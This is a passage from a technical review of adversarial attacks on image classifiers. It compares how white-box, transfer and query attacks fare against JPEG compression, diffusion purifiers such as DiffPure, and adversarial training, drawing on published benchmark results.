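DEM uses a similar transformation to input diversity but averages over several copies, which raises the success rate against HGD from 42.0% to 74.8%. More copies of one transformation are not always enough, because DEM barely improved on input diversity against NRP, while attacks that used a wider range of transformations did much better.

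The benchmark counts every wrong label as a success, even when the model also misclassifies the clean image. I-FGSM scores 42.3% against NRP, higher than against any undefended network other than the surrogate, so many of those errors would probably occur without the attack. Even if all of I-FGSM's successes were images misclassified when clean, OPS would still have caused errors on about 98% of the initially correct images for HGD, 87% for NRP and 88% for DiffPure.

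OPS averaged a 96.5% success rate against the seven undefended networks other than the surrogate. HGD therefore gave no visible protection from it, and DiffPure gave little. The comparison is approximate because the tables do not report the same classifier with and without each preprocessor. It also applies only to the large budget of 16/255, since OPS transfers far less often at 4/255 even without a defence.

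HGD looks almost perfect against I-FGSM but useless against OPS. A low transfer rate against a preprocessing defence may therefore reflect the choice of attack more than the strength of the defence.

### White-box and transfer attacks on one platform

The results so far come from separate studies with different images and budgets. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) instead ran white-box, transfer and query attacks on the same defended classifiers. One of its CIFAR-10 defences applies JPEG compression to each image before a ResNet-56 classifies it. The table gives that network's accuracy at a budget of 8/255, with and without compression. The white-box and transfer attacks both use I-FGSM (called BIM in the benchmark), and the query attack is NATTACK, which uses the target's scores to learn where to search for adversarial examples.

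| Attack | No defence (%) | JPEG compression (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6 | 80.9 |
| White-box | 0.0 | 3.2 |
| Transfer | 70.3 | 58.9 |
| Query | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Among images that the network initially classified correctly, compression reduced white-box success from 100% to about 96%, while transfer success rose from about 24% to 27%. Compression therefore did not protect against either attack. It also lowered clean accuracy by almost 12 points, which left the defended classifier less accurate than the undefended one under the transfer attack.

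JPEG compression probably failed to stop the transfer attack because the surrogate network was trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training. Perturbations computed on such networks contain more low frequencies, so compression removes less of them. The small images matter too, because they contain little fine detail. Compression may also have left some images closer to being misclassified before the attack began.

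Using an undefended ResNet-152 as the surrogate on ImageNet, Dong and colleagues concluded that simple input transformations such as JPEG compression and reduced bit depth made networks slightly more robust. Momentum and input diversity improved transfer on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10. The team tentatively attributed this to ImageNet's larger images, on which plain iterative attacks overfit more easily. But the two tests also used different surrogates. Jiang and Chen later found that input diversity hurts transfer from adversarially trained surrogates even on ImageNet, so image size may not be the main cause.

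The white-box attacks in this benchmark were adaptive and used approximate or averaged gradients where a defence masked the true ones. Without this adaptation, JPEG's rounding would have given I-FGSM a gradient of zero, and accuracy would have stayed close to the clean 80.9%. JPEG compression would then have seemed to stop white-box attacks almost completely while letting transfer attacks through.

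The query attack would have exposed the mistake, since it reduced accuracy to 0.0% without using gradients. It did slightly better than the adaptive white-box attack, so the 3.2% accuracy in the table is also a little too high.

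## Diffusion-based purification under both kinds of attack

A diffusion purifier covers an image's fine detail with random noise and then regenerates it with a generative model, whereas a blur or JPEG compression removes the same kinds of detail from every image. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced DiffPure, the best-known diffusion purifier, in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. They reported that, under white-box attacks with a limit on the change to each pixel, DiffPure kept more accuracy than the adversarially trained networks in their comparison that had used no extra data.

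Much of that lead came from poor gradients, and better white-box attacks have since removed it. Transfer attacks have improved too. At a small budget, perturbations computed without a purifier almost never get past DiffPure, but those computed through a low-compute diffusion purifier get past it more than half the time.

### How DiffPure works

A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that gradually turns images into noise. DiffPure runs that process only part of the way. It first mixes the incoming image $x_a$ with Gaussian noise $\eta$:

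$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\;x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\;\eta.$$

The time $t^*$ lies between 0 and 1. As it grows, $\alpha$ falls from 1 towards 0, so less of the image remains and the noise increases. Nie and colleagues used $t^* = 0.1$ for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, and $t^* = 0.15$ for ImageNet with a budget of 4/255.

The purifier then works back from $t^*$ to 0 in small steps of length $\Delta$:

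$$x \leftarrow x + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\left[x + 2\,s_\theta(x,t)\right]\Delta + \sqrt{\beta(t)\,\Delta}\;z.$$

The network $s_\theta$ estimates the direction that would make the noisy image more probable, $\beta(t)$ is the rate at which the first stage added noise at time $t$, and $z$ is fresh noise. With $\Delta = 0.001$, a CIFAR-10 image passes through the network 100 times. An ordinary classifier, which needs no retraining, then labels the result.

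At $t^* = 0.1$, the usual noise schedule adds noise with a standard deviation of about 41/255, five times the perturbation budget. This hides the perturbation in any single pixel. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and the length of a perturbation that uses the full budget in all of them is about ten times the standard deviation of the noise along the perturbation's direction. The noisy image therefore still contains a clear trace of the perturbation.

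Nie and colleagues proved that added noise steadily narrows the statistical gap between clean and adversarial images, but their proof does not quantify the gap that remains at $t^*$. They also derived an upper bound on the distance between the purified image and the clean one. That bound is smallest when $t^*$ is 0 and DiffPure does nothing, so it supports adding little noise but does not show that the perturbation disappears. In their experiments, clean accuracy fell steadily as $t^*$ grew, while robust accuracy rose and then fell.

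### Why direct attacks struggled

Backpropagation normally stores the intermediate results of every operation, so its memory use grows with the number of times the image passes through the denoising network. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes the failure of earlier attacks against diffusion purifiers to this memory use, along with randomness and vanishing or exploding gradients.

DiffPure adds random noise in both the forward and reverse stages, and each extra sample in an expectation-over-transformation (EOT) average requires another full purification. When Nie and colleagues removed the fresh noise from the reverse steps, DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack fell from 70.64% to 39.86%.

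That drop could mean that random steps make the classifier safer, or only that they hinder the attacker. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) supports the second explanation. It tested diffusion purifiers with a deterministic white-box attack and concluded that they rely on randomness to evade effective attack directions and do little to remove the perturbation itself.

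BPDA avoids most of the computational burden, but its identity approximation suits only steps that barely change a clean image. Wang, Zheng and colleagues mapped how several purifiers alter clean inputs and found that filters and JPEG compression stayed fairly close to the identity, while diffusion purifiers made larger, structured changes. Each pixel that a diffusion purifier redraws probably also depends on its whole neighbourhood, whereas BPDA treats it as depending only on the input pixel in the same place.

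### Better gradients

Nie and colleagues computed gradients with the adjoint method. It treats the reverse process as a differential equation and finds the gradient by solving a second equation from the output back to the input, which uses constant memory. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on that of the numerical solver.

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found that the solver's errors can be serious. They tested the adjoint method on SODEF, a defence that also relies on a differential equation but is small enough for ordinary backpropagation. Under AutoAttack, SODEF's accuracy was 57.76% with adjoint gradients and 49.28% with full gradients. The same classifier without SODEF kept 53.69%, so the adjoint gradients made SODEF appear to improve robustness when it actually reduced it.

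DiffPure was too large for full backpropagation, so Lee and Kim used a shortened copy. The copy uses a sampling method called DDIM to remove the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. The attacker backpropagates through the copy and uses the gradient against the full purifier. Like BPDA, this method is in effect a transfer attack from a near-copy of the target.

*ADBM* (2024) provides evidence that a copy of the purifier with fewer reverse steps is a close enough approximation of the full one. With DDIM sampling, DiffPure's robust accuracy stayed between 41.02% and 42.16% whether the purifier took 100 reverse steps or one. But with DiffPure's usual random sampling, using a single step reduced accuracy on clean images to 17.58%.

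Lee and Kim also found that plain PGD with averaged gradients beat AutoAttack by almost 17 percentage points. One likely reason is that AutoAttack stops attacking an image once the classifier mislabels it, even though the next random purification may restore the right label.

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued in *DiffHammer* that averaging gradients over the noise can mislead an attack. Suppose half of all noise draws lead to a wrong label if a certain pixel rises by 0.02, and the other half if it falls by 0.02. The two sets of gradients cancel, so the averaged attack leaves the pixel unchanged and fails. An attacker who followed only one set would fool the classifier on half of all purifications.

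DiffHammer therefore estimates which of the sampled purifications share a weakness and gives their gradients more weight. To save time, it combines the gradients at the purifier's output and backpropagates the result through only one purification.

Some techniques from transfer attacks also strengthened the attack, even when Wang, Fu and colleagues computed gradients through the purifier. DiffPure's average accuracy was 52.73% under PGD, 45.64% under momentum with input diversity, and 45.04% under momentum with blurred gradients. The techniques probably kept the perturbation from overfitting to particular draws of noise.

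In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) traced part of the remaining robustness to programming errors. In some implementations, rounding made the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the forward pass. Others omitted a path from the input to the loss in purifiers guided by the original image. Kassis and colleagues corrected these errors and processed the noise samples in parallel, which let them average over many more samples.

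### One purification or ten

Nie and colleagues tested each final adversarial image with a single purification. An attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly is more likely to succeed. If each purification has a 10% chance of producing a wrong label, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten will produce one. Wang, Fu and colleagues therefore also report worst-case accuracy, which counts an image as robust only if all ten purifications lead to the right label.

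The table gives DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. The last five rows use a larger classifier than the first four. Each study tested 256 or 512 images.

| Study | Attack | Gradient | Noise samples per step | Scoring | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack | Adjoint | 20 | One purification | 70.64 |
| Lee and Kim | PGD | Adjoint | 20 | One purification | 74.38 |
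| Lee and Kim | AutoAttack | Short copy | 20 | One purification | 63.60 |
| Lee and Kim | PGD | Short copy | 20 | One purification | 46.84 |
| Wang, Fu and colleagues | DiffHammer | Selective | 10 | Average of ten | 42.54 |
| Wang, Fu and colleagues | DiffHammer | Selective | 10 | Worst of ten | 22.66 |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack | Corrected | 10 | Majority of ten | 39.45 |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack | Corrected | 10 | Worst of ten | 17.19 |
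| Kassis and colleagues | DiffHammer | Corrected | 10 | Worst of ten | 10.16 |

Testing with BPDA would have made DiffPure look far more robust, since DiffPure kept 81.40% accuracy against it in Nie and colleagues' tests and 81.45% in Lee and Kim's.

Better gradients account for the fall in accuracy from about 70% to the mid-40s, and stricter scoring accounts for most of the later fall. In a separate test with one purification per image and only ten attack steps, Kassis and colleagues measured 48.05% accuracy, close to Lee and Kim's 2023 result. Worst-of-ten scoring also counts errors that no attacker caused. Wang, Fu and colleagues found that DiffPure classified clean images correctly 90.98% of the time on average, but only 76.56% of the images were classified correctly in all ten purification runs.

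The worst-of-ten figure suits a system that allows retries, such as a login. A transfer attacker usually gets one attempt, so the single-purification results are the fairer comparison. By that measure, white-box attacks now make DiffPure misclassify roughly half of the CIFAR-10 images it would otherwise get right.

Correcting the gradients still made a clear difference under the same scoring. Worst-case accuracy was 31.05% under PGD in Wang, Fu and colleagues' tests and 17.19% in the corrected evaluation. The comparison table in *DiffBreak* mistakenly swaps the 31.05% with the figure for another purifier. The attack algorithm also changed, so the gradients may not explain the whole gap.

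Kassis and colleagues reject the idea that noise draws fall into fixed groups with conflicting weaknesses. They argue on theoretical grounds that accurate gradients pass through every step of the denoising network, so an attacker can steer what the purifier generates. This describes what the attack optimises but does not guarantee success, so their case depends on the experiments, which are mixed. With corrected gradients, DiffHammer succeeded against DiffPure on 18 more of 256 images than the standard attack under worst-of-ten scoring, which seems too many to dismiss as noise. Against GDMP, a guided diffusion purifier, it did worse than the standard attack under majority voting, leaving 25.39% accuracy compared with 16.8%.

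On ImageNet at 4/255, Kassis and colleagues averaged 16 noise samples per step and evaluated each image using eight purifications. A WideResNet-50-2 defended by DiffPure had 12.11% accuracy in the worst case and 29.69% by majority vote. Nie and colleagues had reported 44.39% for the same architecture.

DiffPure can also weaken a classifier that is already robust. When Wang, Fu and colleagues placed it in front of a network with 60.0% robust accuracy, average accuracy under their strongest attack on the combined system was 51.75%. Nie and colleagues, however, found that DiffPure improved an adversarially trained network under AutoAttack with adjoint gradients.

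### Newer purifiers and other perturbations

MimicDiffusion starts from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the denoising. Its original evaluation reported 92.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the attack in that evaluation received almost no useful gradient. Kassis and colleagues point out that the guidance is itself a gradient, so an attacker has to differentiate a second time, which standard software does not do by default. When they did so, with 128 noise samples, accuracy fell to 25.78% by majority vote and to 2.73% if a single error among 128 purifications counted as failure.

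They also designed an attack that makes smooth changes with a chain of small blurs whose weights vary by pixel. It limits the change in LPIPS, a measure of visual difference based on a neural network's internal features, instead of the change to each pixel. Even with majority voting over 128 purifications, DiffPure kept only 2.73% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with one classifier and 3.13% with another. On ImageNet, accuracy fell to 0% with all three classifiers. These results can't be compared directly with those of the attacks at 8/255 because the limits differ, but they fit the earlier evidence that smooth perturbations survive filtering better.

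*TARO* (2026) repeats this attack on CIFAR-10 with 20 noise samples and also finds 0.0% accuracy for a version of DiffPure built on a newer diffusion model. *TARO*'s own purifier did substantially better, both under direct attack and against perturbations transferred from the DiffPure version. MimicDiffusion's first results also looked strong, so the new purifier needs independent attacks before these results can be treated as strong evidence of robustness.

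### Transfer from one purifier to another

The direct attacks all require the target purifier's weights. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested how much an attacker can achieve with a different purifier. They placed each of eight purifiers in front of the same undefended ResNet-50 and used 500 images from the NIPS 2017 competition. Three purifiers were simple: a mean filter, a Gaussian filter that also adds slight noise, and JPEG compression at 20% quality. The other five were DiffPure and four more recent diffusion purifiers.

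The surrogate was the same ResNet-50 behind a DDIM purifier with only three denoising steps. The main attack, called PGDTransfer, ran 40 steps of ordinary PGD through this system, with five noise samples per step. The perturbed images were then submitted unchanged to the eight targets.

The table gives success rates in per cent at a budget of 4/255. "Bare classifier" means that PGD computed its perturbations without purification. The BPDA attack used the same DDIM purifier on the forward pass and replaced it with the identity on the backward pass.

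| Target purifier | Errors on clean images | PGD on bare classifier | PGD through Gaussian filter | BPDA with DDIM | PGD through DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 13.0 | 31.4 | 99.8 | 77.6 | 94.2 |
| Gaussian filter | 11.0 | 32.8 | 100.0 | 81.8 | 96.2 |
| JPEG | 10.6 | 19.4 | 39.4 | 54.2 | 82.2 |
| DiffPure | 4.8 | 6.0 | 7.8 | 15.8 | 63.6 |
| MimicDiffusion | 7.6 | 24.8 | 54.8 | 48.6 | 80.8 |
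| ContrastDiff | 4.6 | 5.0 | 7.8 | 15.8 | 58.0 |
| DCDefense | 4.4 | 6.0 | 10.6 | 22.6 | 69.6 |
| SSNI | 2.2 | 6.2 | 16.2 | 64.0 | 91.2 |
| None | 0.0 | 100.0 | 72.4 | 88.8 | 87.6 |

Wang, Zheng and colleagues report averages of 25.7% for PGD on the bare classifier and 80.4% for PGD through DDIM, but both averages include the undefended classifier in the last row. For the eight purifiers alone, the averages are about 16.5% and 79.5%.

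Their protocol calls for images that every system classifies correctly. The errors on clean images suggest that they selected images using only the bare ResNet-50, because a deterministic mean filter could not otherwise misclassify 13% of them. These errors account for most of the apparent success against DiffPure, ContrastDiff and DCDefense of PGD computed on the bare classifier. After the correction for clean errors introduced earlier, that attack causes DiffPure to misclassify only about 1.3% of the images it would have got right, while PGD through DDIM causes it to misclassify about 62%.

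Targeted attacks, which largely screen out clean errors and general damage to the image, confirm the difference. At 16/255, targeted PGD on the bare classifier succeeded on at most 5.8% of images behind any purifier. Through DDIM, it reached the chosen label on 62.0% to 96.6%. Untargeted attacks through DDIM succeeded on at least 97.0% of images at 8/255 and on every image at 16/255, for all eight purifiers. (OPS, which ignores the purifier, reached 88.9% against DiffPure at 16/255 in the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues.)

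The two DDIM columns differ only in the gradient, since both attacks used the same surrogate purifier in the forward pass, the same budget, and the same number of steps. Replacing BPDA's identity with the true gradient raised success against DiffPure from 15.8% to 63.6%, but made a much smaller difference against the mean and Gaussian filters. This supports the explanation that the identity approximates simple filters well and diffusion purifiers badly.

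A surrogate that needed little compute was enough to attack DiffPure. The attack success rate was 57.6% with one denoising step, 63.6% with three and 64.0% with five. The number of noise samples mattered more, with success rising from 49.0% with one sample to 63.6% with five and 67.4% with ten. The standard setting took 2.3 minutes per image, while ten samples took 21.4 minutes because they did not all fit in memory at once.

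More specialised attacks did no better when Wang, Zheng and colleagues ran them through the same surrogate. Against DiffPure, DiffAttack reached 60.0%, DiffHammer 47.2% and the smooth attack from *DiffBreak* 53.0%. The smooth attack had a tighter visual limit in these tests than in its original ones, so this result does not contradict its earlier success.

Simple filters were poor surrogates for most diffusion purifiers. PGD attacks through the Gaussian filter fooled the classifier on nearly every image defended by the mean filter, but on only 7.8% of those defended by DiffPure. Attacks through the mean filter fooled it on 7.4% of the images defended by DiffPure. Attacks through DDIM, however, transferred well to both filters.

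Wang, Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the parts of a perturbation that each purifier leaves intact. An attack through a weak filter can rely on changes that a diffusion purifier later removes, while an attack through DDIM has to find changes that survive stronger purification. MimicDiffusion is a partial exception, since PGD through the Gaussian filter succeeded against it 54.8% of the time. MimicDiffusion uses the input only as a guide, which may let through changes that DiffPure's noise would hide.

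### How far the transfer result reaches

In these tests, only the purifier differs between the surrogate and the targets. They all use the same ResNet-50, so the attacker knows the classifier's exact weights. Wang, Zheng and colleagues chose this design to isolate the purifier's effect, and they argue that a shared classifier does not make transfer inevitable. The poor results from the filter surrogates support this argument. But the tests don't show that the attack would work against an unknown classifier, and attacks between different undefended networks transferred poorly at the same budget of 4/255.

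Wang, Zheng and colleagues do not state whether the target diffusion purifiers use the same pre-trained denoising network as the DDIM surrogate. If the targets do use the same network, part of the transfer could come from shared weights, and a defender who trained a separate diffusion model might be safer than the table suggests.

They also report no white-box attacks on the five diffusion targets, so the normalised transfer rate is unknown. A rough comparison is possible with Nie and colleagues' white-box test on ImageNet, which also used a ResNet-50 and a budget of 4/255. In that test, AutoAttack caused errors on about 40% of the images that DiffPure had classified correctly. PGD transferred from the DDIM surrogate caused errors on about 62%. The images and classifier details may differ, but a transfer attack beating a white-box attack by this much is a common sign of a weak white-box test.

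The anomaly disappears under the stronger white-box attack by Kassis and colleagues. That attack caused about 61% of the correctly classified images to be misclassified by majority vote and about 84% in the worst case, although with a different classifier. An attacker who knows the classifier but not the purifier may therefore be nearly as successful when attacking through a three-step substitute.

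## Adversarial training under both kinds of attack

Filters and purifiers don't change the classifier's weights, so the classifier is as vulnerable as before to any perturbation that gets through them. Adversarial training, which does change the weights, cuts the success of white-box attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50 by a little more than half, and that of most transfer attacks from undefended surrogates by about 95%.

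### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training minimises the loss at the worst perturbation within the budget. If the loss is close to a straight line over that range, the worst perturbation is the FGSM step, and the loss there is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \epsilon\sum_i |g_i|,$$

where $g_i$ is the slope of the loss in pixel $i$. To keep this sum small, the network has to learn smaller input gradients. PGD also finds places where the loss rises faster than a straight line would predict, so training on its perturbations makes the loss surface flatter. (Training on a one-step attack lacks this pressure and can end in gradient masking instead.) The perturbed image must still receive the right label, so training also pushes the decision boundary away from the training images. An image's margin is its distance from that boundary, measured here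 as the smallest budget that can change the label.

Smaller gradients help only if they increase the margin. For a linear classifier with score $s$ and weights $w_i$,

$$\text{margin} = \frac{|s(x)|}{\sum_i |w_i|}.$$

Dividing all the weights and the constant by ten makes both the score and its gradient ten times smaller, so the margin stays the same.

The three-pixel cat classifier from earlier had the score $4x_1 - 3x_2 + 2x_3 - 1.2$. Suppose adversarial training changes it to $2x_1 - 0.5x_2 + 0.5x_3 - 0.7$. The table shows what happens to two cat pictures.

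| Cat picture | Original score | Original margin | Retrained score | Retrained margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (0.50, 0.50, 0.50) | 0.30 | 0.033 | 0.30 | 0.100 |
| Uneven (0.35, 0.30, 0.50) | 0.30 | 0.033 | 0.10 | 0.033 |

With a budget of 0.05, a white-box attacker can fool the original classifier on both pictures but the retrained one only on the uneven picture. The retrained classifier relies mostly on the first pixel, which is dark in that picture. Its weights are smaller because it uses little of the evidence from the other two pixels. Real networks seem to lose evidence in a similar way, which is one likely reason adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy.

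Researchers have also trained networks for these properties more directly. On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, at a budget of 8/255, a network trained for low curvature has a robust accuracy of 38.50%, one trained for large margins 41.44%, and one trained for a locally linear loss 52.84%. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network scores 44.04%, and an ordinary network 0.0%. The architectures differ, so the ranking is weak evidence of which method works best, but all three properties appear to contribute to robustness.

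### Why white-box attacks still succeed

The gradients of an adversarially trained network are smaller, but they still point towards its errors. Mądry and colleagues reported 46% robust accuracy in 2017, and AutoAttack's 44.04% is only slightly lower, whereas better attacks reduced several masking defences from the same period to zero. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compares PGD and AutoAttack on 1,000 ImageNet images. For 11 RobustBench networks, AutoAttack lowered accuracy by only 2.3 to 6.0 percentage points more than PGD did. A large gap would have suggested that the gradients were hard for PGD to use.

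White-box attacks succeed because many test images are still closer to the decision boundary than the attack budget. Training pushes the boundary away from the training images, but this does not fully carry over to new ones. More data helps a great deal. One recent training method reaches 57.09% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the standard training set and 67.73% with 20 million extra synthetic images, although the two networks differ slightly in depth.

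The best CIFAR-10 network on the leaderboard was trained with 300 million synthetic images. It classifies 93.68% of images correctly when they are clean and 73.71% under attack, so white-box attacks succeed on about 21% of the images it initially gets right. For Mądry and colleagues' network, the figure is about 49%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best accuracy under attack on RobustBench at the same budget is 42.66%.

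*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists MeanSparse Swin-L as the top result for ImageNet at 4/255, with 62.12% robust accuracy and 78.80% clean accuracy. MeanSparse adds an operation to an adversarially trained network to suppress small variations in its internal features. The 62.12% may be too high because it comes from AutoAttack alone. On CIFAR-10, MeanSparse had 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, apparently better than the 73.71% of the network it was built on, but Auto-PGD with BPDA lowered its accuracy to 73.10%, eliminating the gain.

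The leaderboard may also be out of date, since Bunzel found no entry newer than 2024. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) describes a very large vision transformer, trained on web-scale data, that substantially beat the ImageNet records of its time. The best robust accuracy so far is therefore probably higher than the best on the leaderboard.

Bunzel compared the leaderboard's 30 robust ImageNet networks with ordinary networks of the same architectures and found that the robust ones were, on average, 8.5 percentage points less accurate on clean images.

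### One network under three kinds of attack

Djilani and colleagues compared white-box, transfer and query attacks on the same adversarially trained networks. They used 5,000 ImageNet validation images, untargeted attacks and a budget of 4/255. Their main targets were two versions of ResNet-50, one trained normally and one that Salman and colleagues adversarially trained in 2020. Since the architecture is the same, differences between the results should come mostly from the training.

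The transfer attacks used an undefended WideResNet-50-2 as the surrogate. Besides MI-FGSM, DI-FGSM and TI-FGSM (the version with blurred gradients), they included several that try in other ways to avoid overfitting:

- VMI-FGSM and VNI-FGSM correct each step using gradients from five nearby points.
- Admix blends parts of other photographs into the image before computing the gradient.
- Ghost randomly rescales the surrogate's skip connections, which let signals bypass layers, to imitate many different networks.
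- LGV trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate and collects 40 versions of it along the way.
- UAP is the fixed, universal pattern described earlier.

Two hybrid attacks, BASES and TREMBA, also use surrogates but query the target, so they are not transfer attacks by the definition used here. BASES attacks ten undefended networks at once and uses the target's responses to set each network's weight. TREMBA trains a generator of perturbations on four undefended networks, then uses the target's responses to search among the generator's outputs. Square Attack uses no surrogate.

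The table gives success rates on the two versions of ResNet-50 and the share of success retained.

| Attack | Kind | Undefended (%) | Adversarially trained (%) | Success retained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | White-box | about 100 | 43.84 | about 44 |
| MI-FGSM | Transfer | 57.77 | 1.68 | 2.9 |
| DI-FGSM | Transfer | 71.31 | 2.20 | 3.1 |
| TI-FGSM | Transfer | 43.59 | 2.81 | 6.4 |
| VMI-FGSM | Transfer | 66.79 | 1.89 | 2.8 |
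| VNI-FGSM | Transfer | 68.00 | 1.72 | 2.5 |
| Admix | Transfer | 77.90 | 2.68 | 3.4 |
| Ghost | Transfer | 64.53 | 1.69 | 2.6 |
| LGV | Transfer | 90.11 | 2.92 | 3.2 |
| UAP | Transfer | 8.89 | 1.02 | 11.5 |
| BASES | Hybrid | 81.08 | 2.83 | 3.5 |
| TREMBA | Hybrid | 89.56 | 3.56 | 4.0 |
| Square Attack | Query | 79.04 | 16.05 | about 20 |

A tenth transfer attack, SGM, succeeded on 1.62% of images against the adversarially trained network, but has no matching result on the undefended one.

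The transfer attacks other than UAP retained between 2.5% and 6.4% of their success, compared with about 44% for AutoAttack. The 44% is based on the assumption, as before, that AutoAttack fools the undefended network on nearly every image. If its true success rate there were 95%, the share would rise only to 46%.

UAP's higher share reflects its low success rate on the undefended network more than the effect of the defence. A few images lie so close to a decision boundary that almost any change can cause them to be misclassified. The adversarially trained network classifies roughly 3,100 of the 5,000 clean images correctly. If the success rates cover those images, AutoAttack fooled it on about 1,370 of them, LGV on 91, MI-FGSM on 52 and UAP on 32. Over half of MI-FGSM's successes could therefore be images that the network would also have misclassified under a fixed pattern.

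Some of the published figures conflict, though not by enough to change the conclusion. With the WideResNet-50-2 surrogate, LGV's success against the adversarially trained ResNet-50 is 2.92% in three tables and 1.33% in two others. The lower figure would reduce the share retained from 3.2% to 1.5%. *RobustBlack* also highlights a fall from 87.39% to 2.17% for LGV. Those figures use a different surrogate, WideResNet-101-2, and compare an undefended ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained ResNet-18, so they mix the effects of the defence and the architecture. For Admix against the undefended network at 4/255, one table gives 99.95% and another gives 77.90%. The lower figure is more plausible because the second table gives 98.28% at the larger budget of 16/255.

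Square Attack's 79.04% is also uncertain. One passage gives it as the success rate before adversarial training reduced it to 16%, but another links 79% to a budget of 16/255 and twice as many queries. According to the text, Square Attack succeeded on more than 40% of images against the undefended network at 4/255. It must therefore have retained between 16% and 40% of its original success rate, still well above the shares for BASES and TREMBA.

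That difference is surprising because TREMBA makes about 4,000 model calls per image and Square Attack at most 1,000. BASES and TREMBA use the target's feedback only to choose among perturbations generated with undefended surrogates, whereas Square Attack can try any pattern of coloured squares within the budget. The hybrids' poor results suggest that few such surrogate-based perturbations work on the defended network. More computation did not help much at 4/255. BASES fell from 2.83% to 2.56% with four times as many inner steps, and TREMBA rose from 3.56% to 5.24% with four times as many search iterations.

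Wang, Zheng and colleagues' transfer results at the same budget, described earlier, support the main finding with other attacks and images.

### Larger budgets and longer attacks

Transfer attacks against the adversarially trained ResNet-50 succeed more often with a larger budget, but most still succeed far less often than white-box attacks. The table gives success rates against that network as the budget grows, along with the share of success retained at the largest budget.

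| Attack | 4/255 (%) | 8/255 (%) | 16/255 (%) | Success retained at 16/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 1.68 | 3.56 | 11.24 | 12.7 |
| TI-FGSM | 2.81 | 5.62 | 17.95 | 21.5 |
| LGV | 2.92 | 5.59 | 15.45 | 15.5 |
| UAP | 1.02 | 2.59 | 9.65 | 13.6 |
| BASES (hybrid) | 2.83 | 5.09 | 13.76 | 13.8 |
| TREMBA (hybrid) | 3.56 | 9.52 | 32.67 | 32.7 |

White-box PGD, by contrast, fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 88% of images at 16/255. This larger budget exceeds most of the network's margins, but the transferred perturbations still mostly point in directions that don't change the prediction. UAP's fixed pattern does almost as well as MI-FGSM at 16/255, so much of the extra success at the larger budget probably comes from general damage to the image.

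TI-FGSM was among the weakest attacks on the undefended network but was the strongest pure transfer attack against adversarial training. It blurs the gradients, which makes the perturbations smoother, and adversarially trained networks appear to be relatively sensitive to smooth perturbations. The figures in the table are not an upper limit on transfer at this budget, because the comparison leaves out newer attacks such as OPS and DRA. In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, those attacks still caused many errors on an adversarially trained network at 16/255.

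Longer attacks made little difference in tests by Djilani and colleagues, who ran them at 16/255 rather than at their main perturbation budget. Raising the number of steps from 10 to 50 increased success rates by at most 3.1 percentage points against the adversarially trained ResNet-50. Several attacks did worse with more steps against a more robust ConvNeXt-L, with VMI-FGSM falling from 6.45% to 5.52%. These drops would be consistent with overfitting to the surrogate. Doubling the number of queries raised BASES only from 13.76% to 14.05%, but TREMBA gained about five points. Djilani and colleagues call the effect of extra queries negligible, which fits BASES better than TREMBA.

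### Does white-box robustness predict transfer robustness?

Djilani and colleagues also attacked other networks from RobustBench. The table lists eight of them at 4/255, from least to most robust under AutoAttack. The ResNets had standard adversarial training. The ViT-S variant replaces the usual first layer with a stack of convolutions. The four ConvNeXt and Swin networks had adversarial training plus extensive pre-training and data augmentation. The transfer average covers all ten transfer attacks, and a dash means the paper's tables give no figure.

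| Target | AutoAttack (%) | Transfer, average (%) | Transfer, strongest (%) | Square Attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.53 | 1.48 | 2.27 | 20.58 |
| ResNet-50 | 43.84 | 2.02 | 2.92 | 16.05 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.87 | 1.77 | 2.78 | 15.09 |
| ViT-S | 34.76 | 1.13 | 1.69 | – |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.01 | 0.75 | 1.04 | 8.90 |
| Swin-B | 27.14 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 8.71 |
| Swin-L | 25.98 | 0.69 | 1.14 | 8.65 |
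| ConvNeXt-L | 25.95 | 0.63 | 1.07 | 8.56 |

Networks that resist AutoAttack better generally resist transfer attacks better too, but not always. For example, AutoAttack fooled ResNet-18 more often than ResNet-50, while transfer attacks fooled ResNet-50 more often, possibly because the WideResNet-50-2 surrogate resembles it more closely. Square Attack doesn't use a surrogate, and its success rates rank the networks in the same order as AutoAttack's.

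Djilani and colleagues found that the relation flattens among the most robust networks, where AutoAttack succeeds on about 27% of images or fewer. They see this as a sign of diminishing returns from better white-box defences. The evidence for a plateau is thin, however. AutoAttack's success differs by barely more than one percentage point between Swin-B and ConvNeXt-L, so there is little improvement for the transfer results to follow. The transfer averages for Swin-B and Swin-L differ by 0.16 points, or about six images. (A ninth network, which mixes a robust model with an ordinary one, is an exception to the general pattern and more vulnerable to transfer than its white-box result suggests.)

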